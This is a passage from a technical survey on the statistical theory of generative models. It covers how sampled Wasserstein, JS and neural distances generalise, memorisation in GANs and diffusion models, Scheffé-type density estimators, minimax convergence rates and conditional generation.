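where ε is the allowed error and Q_n is a sample from Q. Two conditions make this realistic. The generated sample has to be new, drawn after training has fixed Q, and it can be only polynomially large, because training has to run in polynomial time.

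The test case is a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each coordinate, so a typical draw has length close to 1. When d is large, independent draws are nearly perpendicular and therefore about √2 apart. Unless the number of draws is exponential in d, it is very unlikely that any two are close together.

If the generator is perfect, so that Q = P, the exact JS and W1 are both zero, but the sampled JS is log 2 and the sampled W1 is at least 1.1. If the generator has memorised the training set, so that Q = P_n, the sampled distances are close to zero given enough generated samples, but the exact JS is log 2 and the exact W1 is at least 1.1. JS and W1 therefore fail the definition in both cases, and anyone judging generators by the sampled distances would reject the perfect one and accept the one that copies its training set.

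Suppose a developer trains a generator on the sampled W1, with the same Gaussian as the target. If the generator produces a Gaussian with the right mean but s times the right spread, then for large d the exact W1 is about 1 − s and the sampled W1 is about √(1 + s²).

| Spread s | Exact W1 | Sampled W1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 0 (always the mean) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

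The sampled distance ranks these generators in exactly the wrong order, giving the best score to the one that always outputs the same point. Similarly, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) note in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* that the sampled W1 systematically favours models that generate blurry images.

Adding a little Gaussian noise to both samples still leaves JS near its maximum of log 2. Arora and colleagues prove that JS remains above log 2 − 1/n as long as the width of the noise, relative to that of the data, is less than a small constant divided by √(log n).

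### Why the neural distance passes

Wasserstein GANs work better than this example suggests they should. Arora and colleagues' explanation is that these GANs actually minimise a neural distance, which, unlike W1, generalises.

Suppose that the discriminators have p parameters, confined to a ball of radius 1, and outputs between 0 and 1. Suppose also that moving the parameters by a distance t changes the output by at most L · t. The theorem says that for some universal constant c, if each sample contains at least

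n = c · p · log(Lp/ε) / ε²

points, then the sampled and exact neural distances differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). A more general version covers objectives like that of the original GAN, provided that the logarithm is replaced by a bounded function.

The proof has to deal with every discriminator at once, because training chooses the discriminator after seeing the sample. It uses a covering argument:

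1. Fix one discriminator. By a Chernoff bound, the probability that its sample average is more than ε/4 from its average under P is at most 2 exp(−ε²n/8).
2. Choose a finite set of parameter vectors such that every allowed vector is within ε/(8L) of one of them. The logarithm of the number needed is of order p · log(Lp/ε).
3. Add up the failure probabilities over this finite set. The total is tiny once ε²n is a large enough multiple of p · log(Lp/ε), which is where the sample size comes from.
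4. Take any other discriminator and compare it with the nearest one in the set. Its averages under P and P_n each differ from that one's by at most ε/8, so its own error is at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2.

The same steps for Q give the other ε/2. Training can reuse the real examples throughout, because the bound for P holds for all discriminators and does not involve the generator.

Halving ε takes a little over four times as much data, whatever the dimension. The dimension affects the sample size only through p and L. L can grow exponentially with the depth of the network, but the sample size depends only on its logarithm. For W1, the same argument would need a finite set that approximates every 1-Lipschitz function. The logarithm of that set's size is of order (1/ε)^d, so the required sample grows exponentially with d. For total variation on a continuous space, no finite set is enough.

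Still, the theorem requires large samples. For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, before the constant and the logarithm. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images, has 50,000 training examples. The theorem shows how the required sample grows, but its guarantee does not cover a million-parameter discriminator trained on CIFAR-10.

*Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* gives a tighter bound and shows that it is nearly the best possible. For networks with k layers of rectified linear units and data within a distance R of the origin, the error of the neural distance computed from n points per distribution is at most of order R · M · √(k/n), where M is the product of the largest weight norms allowed in each layer. The number of parameters no longer appears in the bound, so a wide network with small weights may need no more data than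 a narrow one.

The matching lower bound applies to every method of estimating the neural distance, not just plugging in the samples. For any method, there are distributions on which its error is at least 0.17 · R · M/√n with probability at least 1/4. The proof is easiest to see in the version for unbounded data, which compares two cases. In the first, P and Q are the same Gaussian, and in the second, their means differ by an amount of order 1/√n. The neural distance is zero in the first case and positive in the second, but the samples don't reliably distinguish the two, so any estimate will often be wrong in at least one of them.

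The two bounds agree except for a factor of √k, which the paper leaves open. Both depend on M, which is 1,024 for ten layers of norm 2. With R = 1, the lower bound then stays above 0.1 until n reaches about three million. (The neural distances themselves can also be larger in such a class, since M limits how strongly the networks respond to their inputs.)

### Memorising as a solution

If a sample is close to P in some distance, a generator that only replays the sample is also close to P in that distance. The sample's empirical distribution P_n converges to P at a rate of n^(−1/d) in W1 and 1/√n in neural distance, but its exact TV from a continuous P remains 1 for every n. Arora and colleagues point out that a generator can be close to P in neural distance even with fairly few distinct outputs. A critic of weak distances can therefore object that a guarantee in W1 or neural distance is worth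 little, since a generator that replays the sample would satisfy it.

Diffusion models have the same problem. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) derives the exact optimum of their training loss on a finite sample and finds that, at this optimum, the generation process returns to the training examples as the noise goes to zero. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) notes that generative models with zero training loss typically reproduce training examples or slight variations on them.

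Schreuder, Brunel and Dalalyan (2020) argue in *Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination* that closeness to P is not enough. They first require that a generator be easy to sample from and that the distance used to judge it be interpretable as a sampling error. P_n meets both requirements, but they call it "pointless" because it yields nothing new. They therefore add a third requirement, that outputs differ from the training examples.

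This third requirement is hard to make precise. Schreuder and colleagues observe that if Q has a density, its TV from P_n is 1. This makes TV useless for training, but one could take it as a guarantee of novelty. The guarantee is weak, because adding invisible noise to the training images also produces a distribution with a density. Requiring a density also excludes data on a low-dimensional surface, which have no density. Schreuder and colleagues instead consider only generators that are smooth transformations of a low-dimensional cube. The outputs of such a generator form a connected set, so they cannot be a finite list of training examples.

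A connected set can still bunch up around the training examples. Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution*, rule this out by requiring the generator to have a smooth inverse, a K-Lipschitz function that recovers the noise from the output. For noise uniform on a d-dimensional cube, they prove that

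W1(Q, P_n) ≥ 1 / (2K(1 + (2Vn)^(1/d))),

where V is again the volume of the unit ball. The same bound holds for any other distribution on the training examples. For d above 2, this separation is as large as a good generator can have, up to a constant. If Q is within order n^(−1/d) of P, then by the triangle inequality it is also within order n^(−1/d) of P_n. So a generator can avoid copying without giving up this rate of accuracy.

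Vardanyan and colleagues trained a second network to recover the noise and penalised the generator when that network failed. Moderate penalties left sample quality about the same on a two-dimensional spiral, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. But they could not show that the penalty reduced copying, because the models didn't seem to copy even without it.

Liang's rates imply that, if P is smooth enough, the best estimators have a smaller exact W1 from P than P_n does, and that this advantage grows with n. Exact W1 therefore distinguishes good generalisation from copying the sample, but sampled W1 is lowest for the copy because W1(P_n, P_n) is zero.

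In *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support*, Chen and Slepčev (2026) change the objective so that copying the training examples no longer minimises it. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface and train a map that takes noisy points back to it. The loss penalises the map for moving training examples, for moving any point too far and for placing it too far from the training set. The most important term requires the map to stay constant along the line from each point to its destination. They generate new examples by adding noise to training examples and applying the map.

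If the training examples cover the surface densely enough, the outputs of every smooth minimiser form a surface of the correct dimension that passes through all the examples. Its distance from the true surface is at most of order h²/δ, where δ is the size of the noise and h is the largest distance from any point on the true surface to its nearest training example. If h is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, this is about 0.001, ignoring constants, so the learned surface approximates the true one much more closely than the training examples alone do. More data still help only slowly, because h shrinks at roughly n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the surface.

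Chen and Slepčev, citing work by Bonnaire and colleagues, also describe why diffusion models often don't copy their training data in practice. The training time needed to produce good samples hardly depends on the size of the dataset, while the time before memorisation begins grows roughly in proportion to it. A large dataset therefore gives developers a long period in which they can safely stop training, but optimising the same loss beyond that period would lead to memorisation.

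### Evaluating with a neural divergence

Held-out data may not reveal copying. If the training and test sets are close in some distance, the triangle inequality makes a generator's distance from one nearly equal to its distance from the other. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that two distances had almost the same values for training and test data throughout the training of diffusion models. These were the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares one-dimensional projections, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of features from an image classifier.

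Gulrajani and colleagues show that any distance that is easy to estimate has this weakness. Suppose m generated samples are always enough to estimate a distance to within ε, and a fixed list of m² of the generator's outputs replaces the generator. A draw of m items from this list will probably contain no repeats, so it looks just like a draw from the original generator, and the distance can change by at most 2ε. If the generator is P itself, the list is a memorised training set. A distance that needs only about 220 samples therefore cannot detect that a model has memorised a training set of 50,000 images.

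They therefore propose that a useful generator should at least be closer to P than the training set is, d(P, Q) < d(P, P_n), under a distance that takes a very large generated sample to estimate. Their example is a neural divergence, for which the evaluator trains a convolutional critic from scratch to distinguish held-out real images from 25 million generated ones. The critic can learn to recognise 50,000 memorised images, but learning to recognise 25 million different ones is much harder. In effect, the evaluator picks a network too large for Arora and colleagues' theorem to apply to the training set.

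Gulrajani and colleagues compared a Wasserstein GAN with a copy of the training set on CIFAR-10, using two measures for which lower is better. The GAN did better on neural divergence from the test set, scoring 12.9 against the copy's 14.7, but worse on FID, scoring 38.6 against 5.63. They also measured how many ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a model that only memorised images would need to beat a well-trained GAN. It would need 1,024 under FID, 32,768 under the neural divergence with a small critic, and more than a million with the full-sized critic.

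The method has its own sampling problem, since the critic can memorise the test images too. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 64 GANs and scored them on test sets of 10,000 and 1.29 million images. The scores from the small set were biased but strongly correlated with those from the large one. A bigger worry is that the divergence resembles a GAN's objective. On CIFAR-10, an autoregressive model scored 16.2 and a variational autoencoder, trained on a bound on the likelihood, scored 18.1. Both did worse than a copy of the training set, possibly just because they were trained on a different distance.

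## Guarantees in one distance for models trained on another

The bounds so far hold for every generator. Training selects the generator with the smallest sampled distance among those the network can represent, and this alone limits its exact distance from P. The limit applies to the distance used in training and, under some conditions, extends to a different one.

### The basic error bound

The model class is the set of output distributions that a generator network can produce as its parameters vary. Let Q̂ be the member of this class that minimises the sampled IPM d_F(P_n, Q), and let Q* be the member with the smallest exact distance d_F(P, Q). Then

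d_F(P, Q̂) ≤ d_F(P, P_n) + d_F(P_n, Q̂)

≤ d_F(P, P_n) + d_F(P_n, Q*)

≤ d_F(P, Q*) + 2 d_F(P, P_n).

The first and last steps follow from the triangle inequality. The middle step holds because Q̂ minimises the sampled distance, so the sampled distance for Q* is at least as large. The exact error is therefore at most the best error in the model class plus twice the sampling error over the test functions. If the optimiser stops at a value ε above the minimum, the bound grows by ε.

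A larger generator network can only reduce the best error, and it doesn't change the sampling error. A larger class of test functions can increase both. The effect on the sampling error is large, for example when the sample is a million draws from the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional unit cube.

| Test functions | Sampling error | What a small exact distance guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, slope at most 1 | about 0.0009 | P and Q have similar means |
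| All 1-Lipschitz functions | at least 0.11 | W1 is small |
| All functions with values from 0 to 1 | 1 | Total variation is small |

Suppose a developer trains with the test functions F but cares about W1. If d_F and W1 differ by at most m for every pair of distributions taken from the model class and P, the same argument gives

W1(P, Q̂) ≤ W1(P, Q*) + 2 d_F(P, P_n) + 2m,

where Q* is now the member closest to P in W1. Chae (2022), in *Rates of convergence for nonparametric estimation of singular distributions*, proves a version with larger constants that also allows for noise in the data. The condition on m concerns only P and the distributions that the generator can produce. F can therefore be much smaller than the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions, and its sampling error can fall much faster than n^(−1/d).

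### The original GAN loss with Lipschitz discriminators

With unrestricted discriminators, the original GAN loss corresponds to the JS divergence, which stays at log 2 for two parallel segments however close they are. Kunkel and Trabs (2024), in *A Wasserstein perspective of Vanilla GANs*, keep the loss but restrict the discriminators. Each one has the form D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), where f is L-Lipschitz for some L greater than 2. Let V_L(P, Q) be the highest value of the loss that such a discriminator can reach, plus log 4, so that V_L is zero when P = Q. For data in the d-dimensional unit cube, they prove that

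min(c₁ · W1, c₂ · W1²) ≤ V_L(P, Q) ≤ L · W1.

With ordinary Euclidean distance, c₁ is log(2 − 2/L)/(2√d) and c₂ is 1/(2dL(L − 1)). When W1 is small, the lower bound on V_L is c₂W1². Both constants shrink as d grows, so the guarantee is weak in high dimensions. For 64 by 64 colour images and L = 3, a V_L of 0.001 guarantees only that W1 is at most about 12, in a space with a diameter of about 111.

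The square comes from the curvature of the logarithm. When f is close to zero, the loss plus log 4 is approximately

½ (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) − ⅛ (E_P[f²] + E_Q[f²]).

The first part is half the Wasserstein GAN objective, and the second penalises large outputs. Suppose a good Wasserstein critic's average outputs on P and Q differ by Δ. If the critic is multiplied by t, the first part is proportional to tΔ and the penalty to t². When Δ is small, the best t is proportional to Δ, and the resulting loss is proportional to Δ².

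Kunkel and Trabs illustrate this with two distributions on two points each. The real data lie at γ and γ + ¼, and the generated data at 0 and ¼, with equal weights, so W1 is γ. The discriminators are lines, f(x) = ax + b. If γ is less than ¼, generated and real points alternate from left to right, starting with a generated one. A steeper line improves the scores of the outer two points but worsens those of the inner two, so the best slope is modest and V is about 16γ². V is 0.143 when W1 is 0.1, 0.0016 when W1 is 0.01, and 0.000016 when W1 is 0.001. Once γ reaches ¼, no generated point lies to the right of a real one, so the steepest allowed line is best and V grows in proportion to γ.

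This example depends on the discriminators being straight lines. A nonlinear Lipschitz function could separate all four points, and V would be about Lγ/2 for small γ. But V can also shrink with the square of the distance when the discriminators are unrestricted. Let the real data have weights 0.6 and 0.4 on the points 0 and 1, and let the generated data have weights 0.5 and 0.5. W1 is 0.1, while twice the JS divergence, the maximum any discriminator can achieve, is 0.0101. With real weights of 0.51 and 0.49, W1 is 0.01 and the maximum is 0.0001.

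For a trained generator, the square turns into a square root. The lower bound gives a W1 between P_n and Q̂ of order √V_L(P_n, Q̂). Since Q̂ minimises V_L, this is at most √V_L(P_n, Q*), and the upper bound limits that to √(L · W1(P_n, Q*)). When the distances are below 1, the result is

W1(P, Q̂) ≤ C · (√W1(P, Q*) + √W1(P, P_n)).

Now suppose that P itself is the output of some Lipschitz generator fed with d* uniform random numbers. The n training examples are then the images of n noise points. A Lipschitz map stretches distances by a bounded factor, so W1(P, P_n) shrinks at the rate for the noise, n^(−1/d*), when d* is greater than 2. If the model class approximates that generator well enough, the original GAN loss has a guaranteed W1 rate of

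n^(−1/(2d*)),

against the n^(−1/d*) that Schreuder and colleagues proved for Wasserstein GANs. Neither rate depends on the dimension of the data space, which explains how the original GAN can work on data near a thin surface, where JS is useless.

These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the original GAN is slower. Kunkel and Trabs trained it on points from a curve in three dimensions, with one noise dimension. They measured the error as the average W1 over the three coordinates. It fell roughly as n^(−1/2) as the number of examples n grew from 10 to 1,000, although the theorem guarantees only n^(−1/4). Clipping the discriminator's weights made the results less variable across 50 runs.

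No program can search over all Lipschitz discriminators. For networks of rectified linear units, Kunkel and Trabs relax the Lipschitz condition, letting the output change by at most a constant times the distance between inputs raised to a power α below 1. The rate becomes n^(−α/(2d*)). To approximate any Lipschitz function to within ε, their construction uses about ε^(−d/(1−α)) weights. If d is 3, α is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, that is 10^30 weights, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The discriminator in their experiment had four layers of 128 units.

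### Learning in total variation

The basic bound is useless for total variation over all events, because TV(P, P_n) is 1 for continuous data. But a restricted model class lets us replace the set of all events with a much smaller one.

Suppose that the model class is a list of N candidates with known densities. For each pair, the Scheffé set A_ij consists of the points where q_i exceeds q_j. This is exactly the event on which the two candidates differ most, so

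TV(Q_i, Q_j) = Q_i(A_ij) − Q_j(A_ij).

There are at most N² such sets, and together they measure the total variation between any two candidates. Yannis Yatracos proposed in 1985 to choose the candidate whose probabilities for these sets best match the sample. Let d_A(P, Q) be the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over the Scheffé sets, let Q̂ minimise d_A(P_n, Q), and let Q* be the candidate closest to P in total variation. Then

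TV(P, Q̂) ≤ TV(P, Q*) + d_A(Q*, Q̂)

≤ TV(P, Q*) + 2 d_A(P_n, Q*)

≤ 3 TV(P, Q*) + 2 d_A(P, P_n).

The first step replaces TV(Q*, Q̂) with d_A(Q*, Q̂), which is allowed because both are candidates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sampling error d_A(P, P_n) is at most √(log(2N²/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.04. The method then finds a candidate whose total variation from P is at most 0.08 plus three times that of the best candidate, whatever the dimension of the data.

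*Minimax Optimal Conditional Density Estimation under Total Variation Smoothness* (2021) calls this guarantee "extraordinary" because the method can pick a good candidate with far fewer examples than it would take to accurately estimate the error of even one.

P need not belong to the list. *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) applies the method to contaminated data, where a fraction of the examples comes from an arbitrary other distribution. For an infinite model class, one can choose a finite list that contains a distribution close to each member, or bound the sampling error through the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the Scheffé sets. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of points from which the sets can pick out every possible subset. *Discrete minimax estimation with trees* (2018) bounds the expected sampling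 error by a constant times √(VC/n). For Gaussians that differ only in their means, the Scheffé sets are half-spaces, whose VC dimension is d + 1.

Some useful classes have infinite VC dimension. *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators* (2026) gives the example of log-concave densities, whose logarithm is concave. Piecewise linear densities approximate them well and have simpler Scheffé sets, so a near-optimal guarantee in total variation is still possible.

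The obstacle is computation. Comparing all N candidates on every Scheffé set takes about N³ operations, which *Density estimation in linear time* (2007) reduces to N² with the same guarantee. Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi proposed a related method, the Scheffé tournament, which compares candidates in pairs. A tournament can reduce the number of operations to order N, with a slightly worse guarantee. But a network with a million parameters, each limited to ten values, gives 10^1,000,000 candidates. A dataset of about 900 million examples is conceivable and would keep twice the sampling error below 0.1, but no computer could go through that many candidates. The method also needs to know where one density exceeds another, and a GAN generator does not provide its density.

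Maximum likelihood avoids the Scheffé sets. Suppose that P is one of the N candidates. A wrong candidate Q can win only if the product of the ratios q(x)/p(x) over the training examples is at least 1. The square root of this product has mean bⁿ, where b = Σ √(p(x)q(x)), so by Markov's inequality Q wins with probability at most bⁿ. Since b² is at most 1 − TV(P, Q)², this probability is at most exp(−n · TV²/2). Adding up over the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the winner satisfies

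TV(P, Q̂) ≤ √(2 log(N/δ)/n).

In the example with a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.058.

This argument holds only if P is on the list. Suppose instead that the best candidate matches P except that it gives probability zero to a region holding 1 percent of P's mass. Its total variation from P is only 0.01, but a thousand training examples will almost certainly include one from that region, which makes the candidate's likelihood zero. Maximum likelihood therefore rejects the candidate, even though the missing region has little effect on the Scheffé estimator. The size of the class must also be limited, because the likelihood has no maximum if the densities can form ever narrower spikes at the training examples. Statisticians therefore use a sieve, a restricted class that they enlarge as n grows.

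Either method also gives a guarantee in W1, because W1 is at most D · TV on a space of diameter D. For the Scheffé estimator,

W1(P, Q̂) ≤ 3D · TV(P, Q*) + 2D · d_A(P, P_n).

The sampling term has no factor of n^(−1/d). The dimension instead affects N and the best error TV(P, Q*), since high-dimensional distributions generally take more candidates to approximate. This best error has to be small in total variation even if the developer cares only about W1. If the generators produce distributions on thin surfaces that miss the surface of the data, TV(P, Q*) is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

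### Smooth densities

For densities with s bounded derivatives in d dimensions, a list of N densities that comes within η of every such density in total variation needs log N of order η^(−d/s). With n samples, the Scheffé estimator's error is then of order η + √(η^(−d/s)/n). Choosing η to make the two terms equal gives the best rate from this bound, n^(−s/(2s+d)) in total variation. On a bounded space, the W1 error shrinks at least as fast.

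An analysis aimed directly at W1 gives the faster rate already seen in Liang's results:

n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d))

Niles-Weed and Berthet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance*, prove that this rate is minimax when d is at least 3 and the densities have a positive lower bound. This means that no estimator can guarantee a faster rate for every density in the class. In the earlier example with ten dimensions and four derivatives, halving the error took about 12 times as much data, compared with 23 times under the bound that goes through total variation.

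The estimator expands the density in wavelets, which are localised waves at successively finer scales, and drops everything finer than some scale 2^(−J). This leaves a density error of order 2^(−Js). Correcting it only requires moving mass a distance of about 2^(−J), so the error in W1 is of order 2^(−J(s+1)). This short distance is the source of the extra 1 in the numerator of the rate's exponent. The sampling error from the remaining scales is of order 2^(J(d/2−1))/√n, and the best J balances the two errors.

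Niles-Weed and Berthet's theorem also covers W2 and higher orders, where the lower bound on the density matters. Without it, no estimator can guarantee a W2 rate better than n^(−1/4), however smooth the densities are, because P may consist of two well-separated clusters, much like the earlier two-point example. Park, Moon and Kim (2026) confirm in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* that W1 does not need the lower bound on the density. They also settle the two-dimensional case, where the best W1 rate is √(log n/n) with or without smoothness. Their proof perturbs a density at about log n scales at once, because perturbing it at a single scale gives a lower bound on the rate of only 1/√n.

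These estimators are practical in low dimensions. For densities with less than one derivative, Niles-Weed and Berthet show that a histogram nearly attains the best rate in W2, and that sampling fewer than order n² points from it gives a discrete distribution that attains the same rate up to logarithmic factors. But a histogram is impractical in 12,288 dimensions, because cutting each axis in half produces 2^12,288 cells.

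### Data near low-dimensional surfaces

Chae assumes that each example is the output of a smooth generator plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and aims to recover the distribution without the noise. In the simplest case the generator has k bounded derivatives and takes d* random numbers as input. Chae compares two estimators by their W1 error, ignoring logarithms:

- GAN-type estimator: n^(−k/(2k+d*)) + σ
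- Maximum likelihood over a sieve: n^(−k/(2(k+d*))) + σ

The likelihood result comes from earlier work by Chae and colleagues. It requires adding noise to the training data, because a distribution on a thin surface has no density and likelihood methods can otherwise fail to converge to it.

The GAN-type rate is always faster, and Chae suggests that this may help explain why GANs often outperformed likelihood methods in practice. The explanation is incomplete because the likelihood rate is only an upper bound, although Chae considers an improvement unlikely. The advantage also disappears if σ is large enough to dominate both errors, and Chae then prefers likelihood methods because they are easier to compute. The GAN-type estimator cannot be computed, since its discriminator class contains a best Wasserstein critic for each pair of possible generators, much as the Scheffé sets contain a best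 event for each pair of candidates.

Chae also proved that no estimator can guarantee a rate better than n^(−k/(2k+d*−2)), and conjectured that this limit is attainable. Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023) showed in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks Are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* that a Wasserstein GAN attains it up to logarithms, for noiseless data and generators with at least two derivatives whose inputs wrap around at the edges of the cube. (The rate can never be faster than n^(−1/2).)

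The table compares the W1 guarantees for ten noise dimensions, with σ set to zero. The guarantees in the first two rows assume only that the generator is Lipschitz, and the others assume that it has two derivatives.

| Estimator | Rate | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN loss, Lipschitz discriminators | n^(−1/20) | about 1,000,000 times |
| Wasserstein GAN, all Lipschitz critics | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |
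| Maximum likelihood over a sieve | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |
| Chae's GAN-type estimator | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |
| Wasserstein GAN of Stéphanovitch and colleagues | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |

In their most general setting, where the surface may have corners or cross itself, Stéphanovitch and colleagues also use a discriminator class that cannot be computed. If P has a smooth density on a smooth surface, they can use neural networks of a specified design for both the generator and the discriminator. Earlier estimators already achieved the optimal rate for such data, but they first had to reconstruct the surface, which takes a very large amount of computation in high dimensions. The GAN learns the surface and the density on it together.

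Their proof moves from a weaker distance to W1. Let d_k be the IPM whose test functions have k bounded derivatives, the same number as the generator. For the distributions in their smooth model,

W1 ≤ C · d_k^(k/(2k−1)),

up to logarithms. With k = 2 the exponent is 2/3, so a d_k of 0.001 gives a W1 of order 0.01. In the ten-dimensional example, the GAN's error in d_k falls as n^(−1/4), and the exponent of 2/3 turns this into n^(−1/6) for W1. As with the blurring argument for total variation, smoothness prevents the two distributions from differing only in fine ripples that the weaker distance would miss.

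The theorem applies to the generator that exactly solves the training problem. The networks can be implemented, but finding the best generator against the best discriminator is a non-convex problem, and the theorem does not show that gradient-based training solves it.

### Conditional generation

Many models generate an output y for a given input x, for example tomorrow's rainfall given today's weather. The target is then a separate distribution Q_x for each x, and most values of x may appear in the training set once or never. Park and colleagues assume that Q_x changes gradually, so that W1(Q_x, Q_x′) is at most a constant times |x − x′|^β, with β between 0 and 1. Their estimator divides the space of inputs into cells of width h and pools the outputs within each cell. Pooling causes an error of order h^β, and each cell contains about n · h^(d_x) examples, where d_x is the dimension of x.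 Choosing h to balance the two errors gives an average W1 of order

n^(−1/(d_y + d_x/β))

when the dimension d_y of the output is greater than 2 and the distributions Q_x are otherwise arbitrary. No estimator can guarantee a better rate. With β = 1, each extra input dimension doubles the data needed to halve the error. Ten output dimensions and five input dimensions require 32,768 times as much.

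The result holds no matter how unevenly the inputs are distributed. A value of x with probability 1/n is missing from the training set about 37 percent of the time, but it adds at most order 1/n to the average error. Rare inputs matter more when the average is of a high power of W1, which gives large errors extra weight. When x and y are both one-dimensional and β = 1, they determine the rate for any power above 3.

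*Extended Wasserstein-GAN Approach to Causal Distribution Learning* (Tamano and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the Wasserstein GAN results to this problem. It applies them to medical and economic data, where x contains a person's characteristics and treatment and y is the outcome. The training loss is the W1 distance between the real and generated outcomes at the same x, averaged over x. The ordinary W1 between pairs (x, y) can be small even when the generator makes serious errors. Suppose two equally common kinds of patient differ by only 0.01 in x, and the outcome is always 0 for one kind and always 1 for the other. A generator that swaps the outcomes has an ordinary W1 of 0.01, because shifting each generated pair by 0.01 in x recovers the real distribution, but its average W1 at fixed x is 1.

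If x takes only finitely many values, the rate is the same as for the unconditional GAN of Stéphanovitch and colleagues. If x is continuous, the inverse exponents add, as in the result of Park and colleagues. For example, an unconditional rate of n^(−1/6) and five input dimensions with β = 1 give n^(−1/11) up to logarithmic factors, since 6 + 5 = 11. This is again the minimax rate.

The guarantee for continuous x applies directly to a method that fits a separate generator in each cell. Extending it to a single network for all x requires a further assumption about how closely that network matches the separate generators. In experiments, the method had the lowest distributional error on a cancer benchmark (0.378, against 0.401 for the next best) and a job-training benchmark (0.209 against 0.293). On a child-health benchmark its error was 0.286, higher than the 0.203 for a method based on random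 forests. Tamano and Imaizumi note that their rates, too, apply to approximate minimisers of the objective and do not establish that non-convex training converges in practice.

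## Whether a small neural distance implies a small Wasserstein distance

A GAN minimises a neural distance, but users usually want a guarantee in a stronger distance such as W1. Zhang and colleagues' result on single rectified linear units gives convergence in W1 but no rate, so it gives no upper bound on W1 when the neural distance for a discriminator of fixed size is, say, 0.1.

### A generator that replays a list

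Arora and colleagues' generalisation theorem shows that a sample from P is within ε of P in neural distance once it has on the order of p/ε² examples, up to a logarithmic factor, where p is the number of discriminator parameters. They point out that the same result applies to a bad generator that only outputs random entries from a fixed list of that many examples drawn from P. With high probability, no discriminator in the class separates this generator from P by more than ε.

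In the earlier example of a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² was 100 million. Suppose constants and the logarithm raise the length of the list to 100 billion. Let P be the earlier Gaussian, with variance 1/d in each coordinate and d = 12,288. A new draw from P is then typically about 1.36 away from the nearest entry on the list, so W1 is at least about 1.36. A generator that always outputs the mean has a W1 of 1. So the generator with 100 billion outputs is farther from P in W1 than the one with a single output, even though its neural distance from P is at most 0.1.

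More training examples for the discriminator would not help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters. A larger discriminator might help. A generator would need more than a trillion parameters to store even 100 million images of 12,288 numbers each, about a million times as many as the discriminator has. A generator smaller than the discriminator therefore could not store that many images, but its smaller size alone probably does not solve the problem, although giving it a suitable form does help.

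### Discriminators matched to the generators

In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) observed that a discriminator class need not separate every pair of distributions. It only has to separate P from the distributions that the generator can produce. They say that a discriminator class F has restricted approximability for a generator class if, for every Q in that class,

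a · W1(P, Q)^α ≤ d_F(P, Q) ≤ b · W1(P, Q),

where a and b are positive constants and α is usually between 1 and 2. (Their general definition allows other increasing functions of W1.) The left inequality rules out serious mode dropping. If the modes of P are far apart compared with W1(P, Q), then Q must contain most of them. Bai and colleagues mostly assume that P itself belongs to the generator class.

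Their simplest example consists of Gaussians in d dimensions with means of bounded length and standard deviations between σ_min and σ_max in every direction. The discriminators are single rectified linear units, max(v·x + b, 0), where v has length at most 1. A linear function is the difference of two such units, so at least one unit detects half of any difference in means. If the kink of a unit lies at the mean of a Gaussian, its average output is 0.4 times the standard deviation in the direction v, so the units detect differences in spread too. Combining these facts with the formula for W2 between Gaussians gives

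W1 ≤ 5 · √d · (σ_max/σ_min) · d_F,

with the constant rounded. If d is 100 and σ_max is twice σ_min, a neural distance of 0.001 guarantees a W1 of at most about 0.1. The factor of √d is unavoidable for discriminators that look in one direction at a time, since two spherical Gaussians with different spreads differ in all d directions at once.

The sampling error of this neural distance is of order √(d/n) when the means are not too long, so if training succeeds, the exact W1 distance is of order d/√n. With a million examples in 100 dimensions, this is 0.1, ignoring constants. The W1 distance between P and a sample of that size from P would still be large.

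For richer classes, Bai and colleagues use discriminators that can compute the log density ratio f(x) = log p(x) − log q(x). The gap for this function is

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P),

so the neural distance is at least the sum of the two KL divergences. (Zhang and colleagues had proved a more general version of this bound.) On an unbounded space, a small KL need not imply a small W1, so the argument also needs light tails. Suppose that under P, every 1-Lipschitz function has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. An inequality of Bobkov and Götze then gives W1² ≤ 2σ² · KL(Q‖P).

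Mixtures of k Gaussians show how this works. If each component has the identity matrix as its covariance and a centre within D of the origin, a network with one hidden layer can compute the log density, and the result is

W1² ≤ (D² + 1) · d_F.

With D = 3, a neural distance of 0.001 again guarantees a W1 of at most 0.1. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, and grows only polynomially with k and d.

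### Invertible networks

The same method works for generators that are invertible neural networks. Bai and colleagues consider networks with ℓ layers whose weight matrices are square, where neither the matrices nor their inverses are too large. The activation function is also invertible, such as a smoothed leaky rectified linear unit, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation between δ and 1 in each coordinate.

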